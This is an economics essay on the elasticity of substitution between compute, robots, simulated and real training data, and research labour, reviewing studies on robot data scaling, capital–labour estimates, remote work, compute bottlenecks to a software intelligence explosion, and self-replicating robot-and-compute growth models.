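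The ratio in the error formula also fits robot training poorly. At the baseline values, if there are equal amounts of real and AI-generated data, adding 10 per cent more AI-generated data would lower output by about 2 per cent. But Wei and colleagues found that more simulated data improved or maintained performance throughout their tests on the real robot, even when it outnumbered real data 200 to one. The bias formula describes those results better, because in it more simulated data brings smaller and smaller gains but does not reduce output if the developer weights the data well.

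### Does any study measure σ?

Chang and colleagues assume an elasticity of 50 between the two kinds of data and label the value discretionary. None of the robot studies above reports one. Wei and colleagues come closest, with a formula fitted to their pair of simulators:

error ∝ S^(−0.332) × R^(−0.397)

R here is the number of demonstrations from the simulator that stands in for the real world. The formula is a product of two powers, or a Cobb-Douglas function, so σ is 1 by assumption. It also has no floor. With 2,000 simulated and 50 real demonstrations, one more real demonstration is worth 48 simulated ones under this formula and 676 under the bias formula. The two formulas would give very different forecasts if compute were abundant. Wei and colleagues note that a related measure of error appears to level off slightly at the largest amounts of simulated data, which favours a floor.

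To estimate σ, researchers would have to vary both kinds of data independently. *SiMDex* (2026) varies only one, testing four amounts of robot data while holding human video fixed. A full design would test every combination of several real and several simulated amounts, and find the best share of simulated examples for each combination. Researchers could then compare combinations that give the same success rate. When the ratio of simulated to real data rises fourfold among these combinations, σ is 1 if the rate of exchange also rises fourfold, and 0.5 if it rises 16-fold.

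The paired-simulator experiments already vary both kinds of data, with three amounts of one, five of the other and 200 trials per policy. Fitting a CES function with a floor to those results would be an easy first step. On a real robot, testing 15 combinations 200 times each would take 3,000 trials, or 50 hours at one minute per trial, plus time to tune the mixtures. At a success rate of 50 per cent, the standard error is 3.5 percentage points with 200 trials and 11 points with the 20 trials that are common now.

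## Can abundant computing make up for scarce physical equipment?

Even if simulation could supply all the data a robot needs, someone would still have to build the robot. Cheap computing can reduce the number of machines needed for a given amount of work, but each of the main ways of doing this has a limit. The closest estimates put σ between computing and other equipment at roughly 0.5 to 0.9, and none of them is based on robots that learn.

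### How software saves equipment

Take a warehouse with a fixed fleet of robot carts. The work they do in a year is

work = carts × most trips a cart can make × share of time in use × share of trips with a load × share of loads that arrive undamaged

Better software can raise the three shares, but none can exceed 100 per cent. If they start at 40, 70 and 90 per cent, perfect software would multiply the fleet's work by 1/(0.4 × 0.7 × 0.9), or about 4. A CES function with equal weights has the same ceiling when σ is 0.67.

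A program that plans all the routes together can reduce empty trips by giving carts something to carry on the way back. Better scheduling helps much less when everyone needs the equipment at once. All the farms in a valley need a combine harvester in the same few weeks, so no schedule will let ten of them share one machine.

Higher utilisation has a different limit because it wears machines out sooner. Running a robot at night as well as by day doubles its annual work, but if its joints last 20,000 hours, the owner has to replace it twice as soon. Using robots more intensively therefore helps most during a sudden shortage. Over a decade it saves much less equipment, except where machines age or become obsolete even when idle.

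Design software can remove material from parts that carry little load. Suppose it cuts the cost of a robot's frame by 40 per cent, and the frame accounts for 30 per cent of the robot's cost. The robot becomes only 12 per cent cheaper, because the motors, gears and battery cost as much as before. The saving applies only to new robots, not to those already in use. A second redesign will remove less material, because the frame still has to bear the load.

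Using software to get precise work from cheap hardware may offer the largest saving. A robot with cameras and fast software can watch the tip of its tool and correct for a loose joint. If that lets a $20,000 arm do the job of a $100,000 one, the same budget buys five times as many arms. But software can't give the cheap arm more strength or reach, and factories would still have to make the extra arms.

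Compute can also help engineers invent better motors and batteries, which would raise these limits. In a growth model, this is technical progress in equipment, not a high σ.

### What the capital–labour estimates measure

No published estimate of σ between compute and robots appears to exist, so modellers use estimates for other pairs of inputs. Most of the evidence concerns capital and labour. Jones and Tonetti cite a meta-analysis by Gechert and colleagues that puts the mean at 0.3, and newer studies by Oberfield and Raval (0.5 to 0.7) and Young (0.4 to 0.5). These studies count computers, lorries and robots together as capital that can replace workers, so their estimates don't show how easily a computer can replace a lorry.

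Estimates of the capital–labour elasticity are still relevant through the task model. If compute is used to plan a delivery and a robot carries the parcel, and neither can do the other's job, then the elasticity of substitution (σ) between compute and robots equals σ between the two tasks. Jones and Tonetti argue that the capital–labour elasticity is an upper bound on σ between tasks.

Suppose wages rise by 10 per cent relative to the cost of machines. If σ between tasks is 0.3 and no tasks move between workers and machines, firms raise their ratio of machines to workers by 3 per cent. But some firms will also give machines tasks that workers used to do, for example by replacing cashiers with self-checkout tills. If that adds another 2 per cent, an economist who sees only the total of 5 per cent will report an elasticity of 0.5. Moving tasks to machines can only add to the increase, so the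 reported elasticity is at least as high as σ between tasks.

Jones and Tonetti set the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) at 0.3. The true value should be lower than that if the meta-analysis is right about capital and labour, but 0.3 is one of many values the bound allows if Oberfield and Raval are right.

The argument also assumes that machines and people are perfect substitutes within each task. Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026) illustrate the alternative in a preliminary draft, *Is Software Eating the World?*, with a firm that makes a dance video. The firm needs both dancing and code that prepares the video for broadcast, and can use people and software for each. Data on the whole firm then show only a mixture of the elasticities within and between tasks. If σ is 0.2 within tasks, perhaps because a lorry needs a driver, and 0.8 between them, an equal mixture gives 0.5,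 which is too low to be an upper bound on the elasticity between tasks.

### Robots and workers

Adachi (2025), in *Elasticity of substitution between robots and workers*, studies how changes in the cost of buying robots from Japan affect wages in different occupations. The estimated elasticity reaches about 3 in US production and material-moving jobs between 1990 and 2007, well above the values for other capital goods. In production and transport jobs, a 10 per cent fall in the cost of robots was associated with a 1.2 per cent fall in wages.

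With an elasticity of 3 between robots and workers, firms in these occupations reduce their ratio of robots to workers by about 3 per cent if robots become 1 per cent more expensive relative to workers. This suggests that workers can fill in when robots are scarce, since people can do much of the same physical work, but it doesn't mean that compute can replace robots. AI that has too few robots to control could plan the work of human packers and drivers instead. The limit is then the number of people, which grows slowly.

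### Computing and other equipment

Two recent studies come closer to estimating substitution between computing and physical equipment. In *AI-Augmented Capital-Skill Complementarity*, Luduvice and Pinheiro (2026) estimate a nested CES function for the US economy. The elasticity of substitution (σ) is 0.24 between skilled labour and equipment, which form the inner nest, and 0.89 between that nest and AI capital. Because data on AI chips cover only a few years, they use investment in computers and peripherals as a proxy for AI capital, which means ordinary office computers are included.

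Luduvice and Pinheiro's standard errors imply a range of about 0.83 to 0.96 for the second figure, allowing for uncertainty in the other parameters. The inputs are therefore only just complements in their data. Most values in this range would allow large gains from unlimited computing if its weight in production were large, but they estimate a weight of only 2.4 per cent. With that weight and σ = 0.89, the ceiling formula implies that unlimited AI capital would raise the combined output of AI, skilled labour and equipment by 23 per cent.

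In the full model, halving the price of AI capital increases its quantity by 89 per cent and output by 1 per cent. Finding more uses for AI would increase its weight in production, and doubling that weight would raise the ceiling on output gains to 52 per cent. But if AI doesn't also become cheaper, doubling the weight lowers output by 1.9 per cent in the model, because the economy then depends more on AI capital that is still scarce.

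Bontadini and colleagues estimate elasticities for nine industries in twelve countries, using averages for 1998–2007 and 2011–2019. They separate information and communication technology (ICT), which covers software, computers and communications equipment, from other tangible capital such as machines and buildings. They use the Morishima elasticity, which can depend on which of the two inputs changed in price, because firms with more than two inputs adjust all of them when one price changes. The ratio of ICT to other tangible capital rises by 0.61 per cent when ICT becomes 1 per cent cheaper, but by 0.54 per cent when the other capital becomes 1 per cent more expensive.

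The estimates by Luduvice and Pinheiro imply a similar pair of numbers. If AI capital becomes 1 per cent cheaper, its ratio to equipment rises by 0.89 per cent. If equipment becomes 1 per cent more expensive, firms replace some of it with skilled labour and some with AI capital. Equipment accounts for 32 per cent of costs in the inner nest, so the ratio rises by

0.68 × 0.24 + 0.32 × 0.89 = 0.45 per cent

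The second number matters more for a shortage of robots, and the two studies roughly agree on it, at 0.45 and 0.54.

| Pair of inputs | σ | Estimated by |
|---|---|---|
| Capital and labour | 0.3 (mean of earlier studies) | Gechert and colleagues |
| Capital and labour | 0.5–0.7 | Oberfield and Raval |
| Capital and labour | 0.4–0.5 | Young |
| Robots and workers, some occupations | up to about 3 | Adachi |
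| Skilled labour and equipment | 0.24 | Luduvice and Pinheiro |
| AI capital and the skilled labour–equipment nest | 0.89 | Luduvice and Pinheiro |
| ICT and other tangible capital | 0.54 or 0.61 | Bontadini and colleagues |

The estimates by Bontadini and colleagues also show that cheaper computing has saved little equipment so far. When ICT becomes 10 per cent cheaper, firms use about 6 per cent more of it and only 0.3 per cent less of other tangible capital to produce the same output. The saving is small partly because ICT accounts for only about 4 per cent of costs. Few of the machines in these data had software for vision or planning, so a factory full of AI-controlled robots might respond more strongly to cheaper computing.

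### Why computers earn a smaller share of income

Jones interprets the share of income that goes to computers as a sign of weak links. Jones and Tonetti report that in the US private business sector, this share rose from about 3.7 per cent to 4.3 per cent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 per cent.

The decline is evidence against a σ well above 1, but it gives little indication of how far below 1 the value lies. If the quantity of computing has grown 100-fold since 2000 relative to other inputs, and its weight in production has stayed the same, the fall from 4.3 to 3.0 per cent implies a σ of about 0.92. At σ = 0.5, the share would have dropped to 0.04 per cent.

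New uses for computers could again hide a much lower σ, and the task model shows how many it would take. If tasks are equally important and computers are equally good at each of theirs, the weight on computing is proportional to

(share of tasks done by computers)^(1/σ)

For the income share to stay at 3.0 per cent with σ = 0.5, computers would need to do about eight times as many tasks as in 2000. With σ = 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti use, they would need to do about 22 times as many. New tasks would also explain why the share rose in the 1990s, when computing was already getting cheaper. A count of the tasks computers did each year would therefore narrow down σ much more than the income share alone does.

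The decline could have other explanations that don't depend on the value of σ. The peak of 4.3 per cent came at the end of the dot-com boom, and the fall is about half as large when measured from the earlier 3.7 per cent. Spending may also have moved between categories. Bontadini and colleagues find that the income share of software, including research on software and AI, has risen sharply since 2017, although mostly within the software industry.

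Cloud computing changes which industry's income includes the return on computing equipment. If a retailer buys a server, the accounts treat part of the retailer's income as that return, but if it rents the same computing from a cloud provider, they treat the payment as an ordinary purchase and the return appears in the provider's income. The retailer's lower return and the provider's higher one roughly cancel in national totals, so cloud computing probably doesn't explain the decline. But the accounts don't count rented computing as capital in the industries that use it, and according to Bontadini and colleagues, this biases estimates of σ in those industries downward. Their estimates leave out the information industry, where much of the missing income appears, so the true values may be somewhat above 0.54 and 0.61.

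### What rental prices add

Rental prices provide a second kind of evidence. The yearly rental price is what an owner must charge to cover the cost of holding a machine:

rental price = purchase price × (required return + wear + yearly fall in price)

Purchase prices alone can mislead about what firms pay to use robots and AI chips. A $20,000 robot with a stable price, 10 per cent annual wear and an 8 per cent required return costs $3,600 a year. Luduvice and Pinheiro estimate that the price of AI chips, adjusted for performance, fell by 27 per cent a year between 2013 and 2024, and they set annual wear at about 16 per cent. With the same required return, a $20,000 chip costs about $10,200 a year because it loses value so fast.

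The algebra behind Baumol's cost disease gives σ from rental prices and spending, provided that firms haven't changed what they use compute for:

change in relative spending = (change in relative rental price)^(1 − σ)

For example, if compute becomes 100 times cheaper relative to robots and relative spending on it falls tenfold, σ is 0.5.

AI services are harder to price than chips. Bontadini and colleagues calculate that the price per token of leading AI models fell by 24.5 per cent a year between March 2023 and March 2026, or by 38.5 per cent a year after adjusting for capability (95 per cent interval 14 to 56 per cent). The adjusted rate also depends on the choice of benchmark scale, because it is calculated by dividing the price by a score whose zero point is arbitrary. If the true price fell faster than measured, the same change in spending implies a σ closer to 1.

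Economists can also use rental prices to detect a shortage of robots without knowing σ. If firms pay $9,000 a year to rent the robot that costs $3,600 a year to own, factories are probably not building robots fast enough, although an owner with little competition could charge the same. As production catches up, the rental price should fall back towards $3,600. A gap that lasts for years would suggest that the supply of some input to robot production, such as motors or magnets, is hard to expand.

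### Remote work and the pandemic

The highest estimate in this debate comes from a 2025 essay by Matthew Barnett for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. He asks how much output would grow if AI could do all the work that people can do from home, while robots made no progress. The remaining work needs a human body or a machine, so his σ between remote and in-person work is close to an elasticity of substitution between compute and physical labour and equipment combined.

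Barnett uses a language model to classify the job tasks in a US government database of occupations, and it labels 34 per cent of them as remote. He puts remote work, R, and in-person work, N, into a CES function with weights of 0.34 and 0.66, and raises R by a factor of 100 to 1,000. The table gives the results for a factor of 1,000. In the last column, half of the people whose remote work AI takes over move to in-person jobs.

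| σ | Output if nobody changes jobs | Output if half move to in-person work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| 1 | 10 | 12 |
| 2 | 130 | 132 |
| 4 | 241 | 241 |
| 10 | 303 | 303 |

Barnett treats an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.5 as a pessimistic lower bound, at which output roughly doubles, and considers growth of more than tenfold at σ = 10 more likely. In the table, output depends much more on whether σ is 0.5 or 2 than on whether it is 4 or 10.

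Barnett's main evidence for a high elasticity of substitution (σ) between remote and in-person work comes from the pandemic. About a third of US workers switched to working from home, yet real GDP fell by only 9.2 per cent between the end of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020, and part of that fall occurred because millions of people stopped working altogether. If remote work were a poor substitute for in-person work, he argues, output should have fallen much further. Fitting the CES function to US data since 2008 gives a σ of 12.9, although Barnett warns that this figure is not robust.

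However, most of these workers changed where they worked, not what they did. Suppose an economy has 10 remote and 90 in-person workers, and 30 accountants start doing the same accounts from home. Remote work rises fourfold and in-person work falls by a third. With weights of 0.1 and 0.9 and σ = 0.5, the CES function predicts that output will fall by 27 per cent. Output actually stays the same, because the accounts still get done and the 60 people still working in person still stack shelves and drive buses. The function can fit this only if remote and in-person work are perfect substitutes. But no accounting work has replaced bus driving, so the episode provides no evidence on whether extra accounting could make up for missing buses.

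The people who switched to working from home had the jobs that were easiest to do there, so their experience is a poor guide to nurses or builders. Government spending supported demand, and GDP figures may have missed a drop in quality, as in Barnett's example of doctors who saw patients by video. All three factors make σ look higher than it is.

Barnett considers another explanation, that far more than 34 per cent of tasks can be done remotely and people went to the office for a small gain in productivity. He says this would not change his conclusion, because AI could then take over more work. But the size of the effect would change greatly. If 60 per cent of tasks are remote and σ is 0.5, unlimited remote work raises output 2.5-fold, compared with about 300-fold at his preferred elasticity.

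He also draws on estimates of the elasticity between skilled and unskilled labour, which mostly lie between 1 and 3 and may be nearer 4 after correcting for selective publication. Skilled and unskilled labour don't correspond very well to remote and in-person work, since surgeons are highly skilled but have to be in the operating theatre. Luduvice and Pinheiro find a similar value, 2.7, between unskilled labour and the bundle of skilled labour, equipment and AI capital. But in the same model, the elasticity is 0.89 for AI capital and 0.24 for skilled labour and equipment, so elasticity can be high between types of worker even when it is low between computing, people and machines.

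The lower bound of 0.5 is no better supported. Barnett takes it from models of how consumers choose between food and other goods, on the grounds that food is unusually hard to replace. Several of the production estimates are lower. At σ = 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti use for substitution between tasks, even unlimited remote work would raise output by only about 20 per cent if nobody changed jobs.

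## How far can a measured elasticity be extrapolated?

Economists usually estimate σ from small changes in the mix of inputs, but forecasters apply the estimates to very large changes. The most direct dispute over this practice concerns AI research. Its two inputs are cognitive labour (the thinking done by human or AI researchers) and research compute (the chips that run their experiments). If AI systems learn to do the researchers' work, a company could soon have a thousand times as much cognitive labour, while its stock of chips would grow much more slowly. How much faster AI would then improve depends on the elasticity of substitution between the two inputs.

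### Two estimates from the same four companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimate this elasticity for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, using 27 yearly observations from 2014 to 2024. They compare each company's research compute per employee with the ratio of wages to the price of computing. As computing became cheaper, compute per employee rose more than proportionally, which gives a σ of 2.58.

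They then replace compute with the number of experiments that a company can run at close to the size of its largest models:

near-frontier experiments = x × research compute ÷ training compute

The factor x is above 1 if researchers can learn from smaller runs. This version gives a σ of −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the true value could be zero, which would mean the inputs are used in fixed proportions.

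An invented example shows how one history can produce both answers. Suppose computing becomes 10 times cheaper relative to wages, compute per researcher rises 100-fold, and the largest models need 1,000 times as much compute as before. If we measure the input in compute, σ is 2. But a near-frontier experiment now costs 100 times as much relative to wages, and companies run a tenth as many per researcher. If we measure the input in experiments, σ is 0.5. In a comparison like this, the two measures always fall on opposite sides of 1 as long as the compute needed for the largest models changes by a larger factor than the other two quantities.

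| Sample or method | σ, compute | σ, near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages as instrument | 2.77 | 0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu say their results are qualitatively similar in all their checks. But calculating compute prices differently lowers the compute estimate to 0.89, which would make the inputs complements in both versions.

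The data don't show which version is right, partly because they contain no direct measure of research compute. Whitfill and Wu assume that it equals one third of training compute at every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, so experiments per employee change only when headcount does. The experiments version fits the data better, but this is weak evidence for it because training compute appears on both sides of the equation.

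*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10 per cent to final training runs. That puts the ratio of experiment to training compute at nine to one instead of one to three, although the two sources may define training differently. A constant error in the ratio would not affect σ, but a ratio that changed over the decade could distort both estimates.

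Whitfill and Wu also point out that adding training compute to the equation should not change σ if the compute version is correct. But adding it changes σ a great deal. This counts against the compute version but doesn't establish the other version, because an extra variable can also make a faulty equation worse.

Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive. They suggest giving research teams random amounts of labour and compute, or, more cheaply, asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Doubling may be too small a change for such a survey. With equal weights, doubling only the researchers would raise research effort by 33 per cent at σ = 0.5 and 46 per cent at σ = 2, and few managers could guess precisely enough to tell the two apart. Ten times as many researchers would raise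 it 1.8-fold at σ = 0.5 and 4.3-fold at σ = 2, but no manager has seen a team grow tenfold while its compute stayed the same.

AI companies now also choose between using chips to run AI researchers and using them for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI grew 100-fold in six months. If AI labour became cheaper relative to experiments, a rising share would suggest a σ above 1. But the share also rises when models learn to do new tasks.

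### What a low elasticity would prevent

The elasticity matters so much in this case because of a possible feedback loop, in which better algorithms provide more AI researchers, who find still better algorithms. Whitfill and Wu write the rate of improvement as

improvement in A = θ × A^φ × (research effort)^λ

A is the quality of algorithms and θ is a constant. The exponent φ describes how past progress affects the next discovery, and λ is at most 1 because researchers working in parallel duplicate some work. If hardware stays fixed and σ is above 1, growth in A is explosive when φ + λ exceeds 1, which they consider possible. If σ is below 1, growth is explosive only when φ alone exceeds 1. In that case progress would explode even with a fixed team of human researchers, which they find implausible.

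This argument assumes that better algorithms don't reduce the compute that experiments need. If an algorithm halves the compute needed for both an AI researcher and an experiment, both inputs double, and so does research effort at any σ. The condition is then φ + λ > 1 again. This requires that experiments on models of a fixed size remain useful. If researchers always need models near the frontier, the number of experiments they can run stays the same, because the frontier models use the better algorithms too.

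### The ceiling on AI progress

Forethought's research note *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses the CES formula to calculate how much faster AI software could improve with more researchers and the same compute. Output is the speed of progress, and both inputs have equal weights today. With ρ = −0.2 (σ = 0.83), unlimited researchers would speed up progress by a factor of at most 0.5^(−5) = 32. With ρ = −0.4, close to an estimate for capital and labour in US manufacturing, the limit is about 6.

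| Increase in researchers | Speed at ρ = −0.4 | Speed at ρ = −0.2 | Speed at ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.38 | 1.40 | 1.41 |
| 10-fold | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 1,000-fold | 4.9 | 10 | 32 |
| 100,000-fold | 5.5 | 20 | 316 |
| unlimited | 5.7 | 32 | no limit |

Forethought notes that estimates of ρ often come from settings where the labour-to-capital ratio varies only about twofold. The three columns are almost identical in that range. Further down the table, the forecast depends almost entirely on the assumption that σ stays constant.

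Forethought considers a ρ between −0.2 and 0 most likely, mainly because it finds a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible. It argues that researchers with unlimited time could design better experiments, stop unpromising ones early and optimise every piece of software. Forethought therefore infers ρ from a judgement about the ceiling rather than measuring it independently. Someone who thinks good experimental design could speed up research only fivefold would infer a ρ of −0.4 in the same way.

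It also argues that the economic estimates cover only additional workers, whereas AI researchers could also become cleverer and faster. In a survey it cites, eight AI researchers gave a median guess that progress would be six times faster if everyone at a company were as good as its best employee. Whether this raises the ceiling depends on what better researchers do. Writing code faster only counts as more labour and leaves the ceiling unchanged, but choosing experiments that are twice as informative effectively doubles the compute, and therefore the ceiling.

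Forethought also argues that AI companies need only one successful route to better systems, and that some routes may not require many large experiments. It gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance that effective training compute could rise 100,000-fold within a year without new hardware.

### A laboratory with an abacus

A commenter on a forum copy of the note *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* imagines an AI company with today's staff whose only computer is a person with an abacus. If the company's analysts gave staff and compute equal weights and set ρ at −0.4, they would conclude that modern chips, about 10¹⁶ times faster, could speed up their research at most sixfold. Because that result is absurd, the commenter concludes that the formula can't hold over such a large change in compute.

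People who expect bottlenecks can reply that the analysts chose the wrong weights. Equal weights make sense only if adding more of either input would be about equally valuable. In the abacus laboratory, another researcher would be almost worthless. If researchers had a weight of 0.1 per cent, faster computers could speed up progress about 30-million-fold under the same formula. AI companies today pay a great deal for both researchers and chips, so equal weights are at least a reasonable starting point.

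The same comment raises a stronger historical objection. It estimates that the compute available for AI experiments grew by about eight orders of magnitude in 13 years, while research labour grew by three or four. With ρ = −0.4 and constant weights, spending on compute should have fallen 40-fold to 100-fold relative to spending on researchers. Yet Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries make up about a third of the cost of training models. If compute accounts for most of the rest, spending on it would have been roughly 80 to 200 times spending on researchers at the start of the period, which is very hard to believe.

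Counting near-frontier experiments instead of compute avoids this problem. The largest models have grown along with companies' computing power, so the number of such experiments has changed much less than compute has. Suppose it stayed constant while effective research labour grew tenfold. With ρ = −0.4 and equal weights today, this would have made progress about four times faster, and the next tenfold increase in labour would make it 2.4 times faster. Large past gains from hiring are therefore compatible with a sixfold ceiling on future gains.

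Forethought replies that the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run has fallen over the past ten years, because training runs grew faster than the total supply of AI compute. If these experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed. This is a good argument against fixed proportions but a weaker one against a σ of 0.7, because at that value more researchers could have made up for a moderate fall in experiments.

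Evidence on algorithmic improvements gives some support to the bottleneck view. Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, reports that the improvements that help large models most also take the most compute to find and test. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates by Gundlach and co-authors that training algorithms improved 2.5-fold a year for frontier-sized models and 1.5-fold for small ones. They add that researchers may have looked for methods that suit large models because compute was growing. If compute stopped growing, researchers would have a reason to look for other methods.

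### Time to redesign

Such a change of methods would raise the elasticity. Forethought cites Charles Jones's hypothesis that firms can't make much use of a sudden increase in one input at first, but later invent methods that suit the new mix. In his account, σ is below 1 in the short run and 1 in the long run.

A robot fleet can take years to adjust to a change in the price of computing. Suppose a robot's design fixes its ratio of computing to hardware, so owners can't change the ratio in existing machines. When computing becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to hardware, designers give new robots 1 per cent more computing relative to hardware, so σ for new designs is 1. If owners replace 10 per cent of their robots each year, the fleet's ratio rises by 0.1 per cent after one year, 0.41 per cent after five and 0.88 per cent after twenty. An economist would therefore estimate σ as 0.1, 0.41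 or 0.88, depending only on how many years after the price change the data cover.

For the same reason, Demirer and colleagues' month-to-month estimates for data and compute probably understate substitution over decades. Within a few years, a robotics company that is short of recordings could fit its robots with grippers that tolerate less precise movements.

Forethought suggests that fast AI researchers could reorganise their own work in days or weeks. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues more cautiously that methods for using many research inputs at once, such as coordinating teams of AI agents, have usually kept up with the supply of inputs but might fall behind if that supply grows extremely quickly.

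The same problem could affect robots. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, it would grow about 390-fold in five years, while the owners in the example would replace 41 per cent of their robots. When growth is this uneven, the short-run σ can remain important for a long time, because the inputs keep changing faster than the equipment that uses them.

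### When σ changes with the mix

More time tends to raise σ, but a more extreme mix of inputs can lower it. A constant σ makes the algebra easy, and other functions let it vary. For example, suppose every unit of compute, C, takes up 0.05 units of physical capital, R, for buildings and power plants, and only the rest is available as robots:

Y = √[C × (R − 0.05·C)]

The elasticity between compute and physical capital in this function is

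σ = 1 − 0.1 × C/R

When C and R both equal 1, σ is 0.9. It falls to 0.5 when C reaches 5 and to zero when C reaches 10. At that point half of all physical capital serves data centres, and output is 2.3 times its starting level. Further compute would reduce output, so firms would leave it unused.

An economist who measured σ and the cost shares at the start, and assumed that σ and the weights were constant, would predict that ten times as much compute raises output 2.8-fold, which is close to the true figure of 2.3. But the same economist would put the ceiling on output at about 320 times today's level, when the true ceiling is 2.3 times. In the bias formula for simulated robot data, σ also fell as one input became abundant.

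Cunningham and colleagues therefore avoid a global σ and ask whether AI currently improves AI research enough for AI progress to sustain its own acceleration. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI models. By their rough calculation, the feedback would be strong enough if each additional point on the index raised research productivity by at least 15 per cent.

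Engineers at Anthropic reported a fourfold gain from AI, after a period in which its models improved by 16 points. Even at face value, that is 9 per cent per point, and Cunningham and colleagues consider the engineers' figure too high. Cunningham and colleagues also expect the gain per point to rise, so the result describes the present and needs regular updating. In a research note on the paper, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, says that the evidence for any single bottleneck is not overwhelming and that a long, rapid acceleration remains possible.

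A growth model can also keep σ constant and let technology change the weights. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), σ between research tasks stays below 1, but progress in AI reduces the share of tasks that only people can do, as automation does in the model by Aghion and colleagues. In the task model, if σ is 0.5 and AI labour is unlimited, halving the human-only share quadruples the ceiling on output.

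### How Britain came to need less land

Land once seemed impossible to replace as an input. The forum post *Explosive growth from substitution* describes a 2025 study of Britain by Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson. Population, wages and the capital stock all grew quickly from 1750. In the old economy, this growth would have made land much scarcer relative to other inputs and raised rents sharply, but rents stayed almost flat. The post infers that production had come to depend less on land, and attributes this to steam power and the switch from fuels grown in fields and forests to coal.

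A high σ could not easily have produced this result without new technology. With constant weights, more labour and capital raise the rent of land at any finite σ. If land starts with 30 per cent of costs and all other inputs triple, rent rises 3.5-fold at σ = 0.5, 2.2-fold at σ = 1 and 1.5-fold at σ = 2. Even at σ = 5, it rises by 19 per cent. General technical progress would push rents up further.

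So either σ was extraordinarily high or the production function changed. The timing makes a change in the function more likely. According to the post, cities and early industry grew from 1600 to 1800 while land still limited them, and growth took off only when steam power spread. If σ had always been very high, firms could have replaced land much earlier. Imports of food and cotton may also have helped, because they gave Britain the use of land abroad.

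An economist in 1700 could have correctly measured a low σ between land and other inputs and still made a poor forecast for 1850. Land did limit output under the methods of the time, but a steam engine could do work that had previously required pasture and hay for horses. Britain did eventually replace land, but describing this as a high long-run σ would leave out the wait for an invention, since a high σ implies that firms will substitute whenever prices make it worthwhile. A shortage of robot data gives companies a reason to look for methods that need less of it, but an elasticity cannot be used to predict when they will find one.

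### From 0.3 to 0.9

Even if σ and the weights stay constant, small errors in σ produce very large errors in extrapolated output. Suppose real-world data stays fixed and has a weight of one third, while compute and robots grow together. The ceiling on output is then 3^(σ/(1 − σ)). The table compares this ceiling with output after a thousandfold increase in compute and robots.

| σ | Output after a 1,000-fold increase | Ceiling |
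|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 3.0 | 3 |
| 0.6 | 5.0 | 5.2 |
| 0.7 | 10 | 13 |
| 0.8 | 24 | 81 |
| 0.9 | 53 | 19,683 |

Raising σ from 0.3 to 0.5 roughly doubles the ceiling on output, while raising it from 0.7 to 0.9 multiplies it by about 1,500. A forecaster whose estimate of σ is 0.8 ± 0.1 can say only that the ceiling is between 13 and about 20,000 times today's output. If compute and robots increase a thousandfold, the same uncertainty puts output between 10 and 53 times today's level.

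## What if the economy can produce its own robots and data?

The ceilings on output in the last table exist only because data stays fixed while compute and robots grow. If the economy can make more of every input, output can grow exponentially even at σ = 0, where no input can replace any other, because all the inputs can grow in the same proportion.

### Robots and compute that build each other

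Suppose building a robot occupies one robot and four units of compute for a year, while building a unit of compute occupies one robot and one unit of compute for a year. These proportions are fixed. An economy with 100 robots and 200 units of compute then builds n robots and m units of compute a year, where

n + m = 100 (robots at work)
4n + m = 200 (compute in use)

The solution is 33.3 robots and 66.7 units of compute, so both stocks grow by a third. The next year, the economy can build a third more of each than it did the year before. If 10 per cent of each stock wears out every year, the economy grows by 23 per cent a year and doubles about every three years, for as long as it can keep making both robots and compute.

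If compute were fixed at 200 units, the economy could build at most 50 robots a year. The fleet would stop growing at 500 robots, because 50 would then wear out each year.

Starting with the wrong mix only delays balanced growth. If an economy starts with 100 robots and 100 units of compute and builds only compute for a year, it ends the year with about 90 robots and 181 units of compute, which is the right mix.

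The elasticity still affects how fast such an economy grows. Suppose robots and compute have equal weights in a CES production function and cost the same to make, and the economy reinvests all its output. If the cost of compute then falls 100-fold, the growth rate before depreciation rises 2-fold at σ = 0, 3.3-fold at σ = 0.5, 10-fold at σ = 1 and about 50-fold at σ = 2.

### The same calculation for the US economy

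Damon Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving (the grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy), applies this reasoning to the United States in his series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). He uses government input–output tables for 2017, which show what each of 398 sectors buys from the others. He adds figures for each sector's equipment and buildings, how fast they wear out, and public infrastructure such as roads. For each good, such as steel,

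output = amount used up in making other goods + replacement of worn-out capital + growth rate × amount in use as capital

Binder solves for the highest growth rate at which all these equations hold and nothing goes to consumption. Every sector keeps its 2017 production methods, so σ is 0 between the products of different sectors.

In the simplest version of the model, labour is free. In the main version, robots and compute replace workers. A robot body costs $30,000 and does the work of about four full-time employees by running around the clock. A server costs $425,000, including its share of the data centre, and replaces about 130 workers. The 130-worker figure depends on a rough estimate of the human brain's computation, which could plausibly fall anywhere within a range of four orders of magnitude.

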